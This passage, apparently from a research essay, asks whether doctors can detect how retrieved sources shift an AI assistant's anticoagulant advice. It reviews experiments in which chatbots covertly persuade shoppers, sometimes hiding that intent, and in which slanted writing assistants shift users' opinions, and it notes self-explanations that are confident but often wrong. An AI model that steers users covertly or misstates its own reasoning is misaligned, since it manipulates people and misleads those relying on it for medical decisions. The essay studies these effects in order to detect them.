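The closest evidence comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The software promoted a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

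| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when its persuasive intent was hidden. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted (80.1% and 68.0%, respectively).

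Every group saw some promotion, so the experiment has no true false-alarm rate and no proper d′. A rough estimate treats the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first as unbiased. The published scores imply that about 10% of its users reported bias, compared with 22.3% of the persuasive chatbot's users. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is not much better than the weak detection in the invented example.

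The chatbots' tactics may explain why so few people noticed the persuasion. The best predictor of choosing a sponsored book was how much the chatbot hedged about the alternatives, followed by how briefly it described them. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. But retrieved similar patients could affect a clinical answer in the same way. Four untreated patients might lead the model to add two more warnings about apixaban and say nothing in favour of withholding it. To detect this influence, the doctor would have to notice that the answer still recommended apixaban, but less strongly than it would have without those patients.

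Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score, but the drop in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, could have been due to chance. Knowing that a book was sponsored did not show people how the chatbot's arguments had affected them. Similarly, a source switch that displays "Similar patients: on" would show the doctor what the model received, but not what difference it made to the answer.

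*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested advertisements placed inside chatbot answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. When the chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon, about half said they had not noticed it.

These results apply only partly to clinicians. A doctor knows far more about anticoagulants than a shopper knows about an unfamiliar novel, and would probably spot a bizarre recommendation. But "restart" and "withhold" are both defensible for this woman, so neither would look odd. The shopping chatbots were also instructed to persuade, which left traces in their language. A patient record in the prompt comes with no such instruction, so its influence may leave fainter traces.

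### Slanted suggestions that match the user's view

People are less likely to notice a slant they agree with. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to argue for one side. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

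The assistant changed what people wrote and, to a lesser extent, what they thought. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few users noticed the slant, and only 10% disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it contradicted them.

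People were not much better at recognizing the assistant's effect on themselves. About 34% of those who already agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed.

This was a survey question rather than a detection task, so someone could find a suggestion reasonable while knowing it was one-sided. No group used a balanced assistant, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their original views only at the end, after the assistant had slightly shifted what they remembered. The difference between 10% and 30% is still large enough to take seriously.

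If the same thing happens with doctors, a doctor who already leans towards withholding apixaban would be the least likely to notice that four untreated patients had pushed the answer that way. Medical training might help, but it doesn't let a doctor see what the model would have written without those patients.

Warning users about an assistant's bias may do little to reduce its influence. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 *Science Advances* paper on two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Most were unaware of the assistant's bias and its influence on them, and warning them before or after they used it did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. The topics included the death penalty and standardized testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views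 on social issues*. Many people already hold opinions on these topics, so the result does not depend on users having no view of their own.

### Controls that do nothing

A doctor could also make the opposite mistake and see an influence that isn't there. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, users often blamed themselves.

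*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect than the earlier work, in which a dummy slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points, between those with a working slider and those with none. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users also found little effect.

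Hsu and colleagues suggest that one reason for the discrepancy is that the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a dummy slider had the real benefit of letting people see more posts.

They also tested four explanations for the placebo effect:

- People expect the control to improve the feed, and judge the result accordingly.
- People enjoy clicking on something and seeing a change.
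- People like having a control available, even if they never use it.
- Shuffling the posts makes the feed more interesting.

The results fitted only the first explanation well. About 30% of the people who had a slider used it, and their satisfaction rose slightly because they felt more in control. The dummy slider increased that feeling at least as much as the working one. Using the dummy multiplied the odds of a high control rating by about 1.5, compared with about 1.3 for the working slider, though both estimates had wide margins of error. Participants did not have to say whether their slider worked, but their feeling of control would not have helped them tell.

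A doctor who turns on the guideline source probably expects a firmer answer, and may think the answer is firmer even when it isn't. Doctors might avoid this mistake because they read more carefully when deciding on a treatment than people do when browsing Twitter, and because they can check the answer against the guideline. But a language model also rewords its answer each time, so a switch that had no effect would still appear to have one.

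### A test for clinicians

A direct test would need written cases, an assistant with source switches, and doctors willing to judge its answers. It could run as follows:

1. For each case, researchers generate at least 20 answers under every switch setting and sort them by recommendation. This shows how much each source really changes the answers and how much they vary by chance.
2. The doctor reads the case and records a decision before seeing any answer.
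3. The doctor sees one or more of the stored answers, depending on the type of trial.
4. The doctor says which sources were on, what they changed (the recommendation, its strength, the reasons or nothing), and how confident these judgements are.

Four types of trial would test different abilities:

| Trial | What the doctor sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden setting | One answer, with a source on or off at random | Hits and false alarms, and so d′ |
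| Working switch | One answer before flipping a switch and one after | How often doctors report a real change |
| Dummy switch | The same, but both answers come from the same prompt | How often doctors report a change that the switch did not cause |
| Conflicting evidence | An answer based on a guideline and past cases that favour opposite treatments | Whether doctors can tell which source prevailed |

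*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial model for the dummy switch. It describes a planned study of 500 people in which every setting of a news recommender leads to the same 12 headlines, so any difference in how people feel must come from the controls. The paper has no results. With a language model, the dummy trials should use two different answers from the same prompt, because a word-for-word repeat would reveal that the switch does nothing.

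The doctor's own decision matters because of what Jakesch and colleagues found. Researchers could compare how well doctors detect a source's influence when it pushes the answer towards their view and when it pushes the answer away. If doctors mostly miss the first kind, averaging d′ across both cases would hide this.

Some of the answers would also need editing, because a phrase such as "Patient 3" or "NICE recommends" lets a doctor identify the source without any skill. Researchers could remove these phrases in half the trials and keep them in the rest to measure how much doctors rely on them. Although the unedited answers are closer to real use, the edited ones better test whether doctors can detect an influence that the answer doesn't mention.

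The test would have to be fairly large. If the true d′ were 0.38, then 100 judgements with the source on and 100 with it off would give a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.73, which barely excludes 0, the value for guessing. With 400 of each, the range would narrow to about 0.20 to 0.55. Forty doctors judging 20 answers each would supply those 800 judgements, but the real range would be somewhat wider because judgements by the same doctor tend to be similar.

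Interpreting the result requires the repeated answers from the first step. Suppose 18 of 20 answers recommend restarting when the similar patients are left out. If 17 of 20 do when they are included, a doctor who reports no influence is probably right. If only 11 do, the doctor has missed the influence and might act on advice without knowing that it depended on five old records.

### Aids that might help

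The simplest aid would put two answers side by side, one generated with a source and one without it, and mark the differences. The best evidence for marking differences comes from news recommendations. In *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) built a news page that updated its suggestions when a reader liked an article. One version highlighted new suggestions in yellow and greyed out those about to disappear, while another replaced the list without marking the changes.

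In a laboratory study by Schnabel and colleagues, nine of 11 people preferred the highlighting. Without it, one said, "I wasn't sure whether anything refreshed or changed". The study did not measure how often people failed to detect changes in this way. Several participants disliked the greyed-out items, which one said "made me panic a bit". In an online experiment with 567 people, highlighting made little difference to whether readers engaged with the new suggestions.

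Marking differences is harder with a language model than on the news page, where a new article appeared because the reader had liked something. A model's wording varies by chance, so highlighting every difference between two answers would mostly mark rewording. The software should generate several answers under each setting and mark only the differences that recur, such as a changed recommendation or a warning that appears only when retrieval of similar patients is turned on.

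Schnabel and colleagues also tested previews, which showed how the suggestions would change before the reader clicked "like". Eight of the 11 participants preferred previews to updates that came after a click. In the online experiment, readers with previews more often looked at the button and then decided not to click, presumably because they did not like the previewed suggestions. Previews are useful for choosing articles for a flight, but in a clinical assistant they would make it even easier to pick the setting that gives the user's preferred answer. Showing the answers from all settings together would be safer.

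Another option is to have the model explain which source mattered. Researchers test explanations of this kind by asking whether they help someone predict how the model would respond to a changed input. The results are mixed:

- Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict another model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations helped both. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker language model and 15 for the stronger one.
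- Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped with predictions about news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used only language models as predictors and looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes. Ordinary explanations did not help. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

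None of these experiments removed a source from the prompt. Still, the medical result and the misleading explanations are reason enough not to rely on a model's explanation of why it recommended apixaban. Context attribution would instead give the doctor a measured estimate of each source's influence, but whether doctors understand such estimates is also untested.

A plain count of repeated answers, such as 11 of 20 with the similar patients and 18 of 20 without, is probably the most promising aid because it shows the influence directly. There is no evidence yet on how doctors would use it. Asking them to guess the switch setting would be pointless with the counts on the screen, so a trial should test whether they understand the counts. For example, after seeing the counts, the woman's doctor could learn that three of the four untreated patients had bleeding that nobody could stop, and then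 decide how much weight to still give the 11 of 20.
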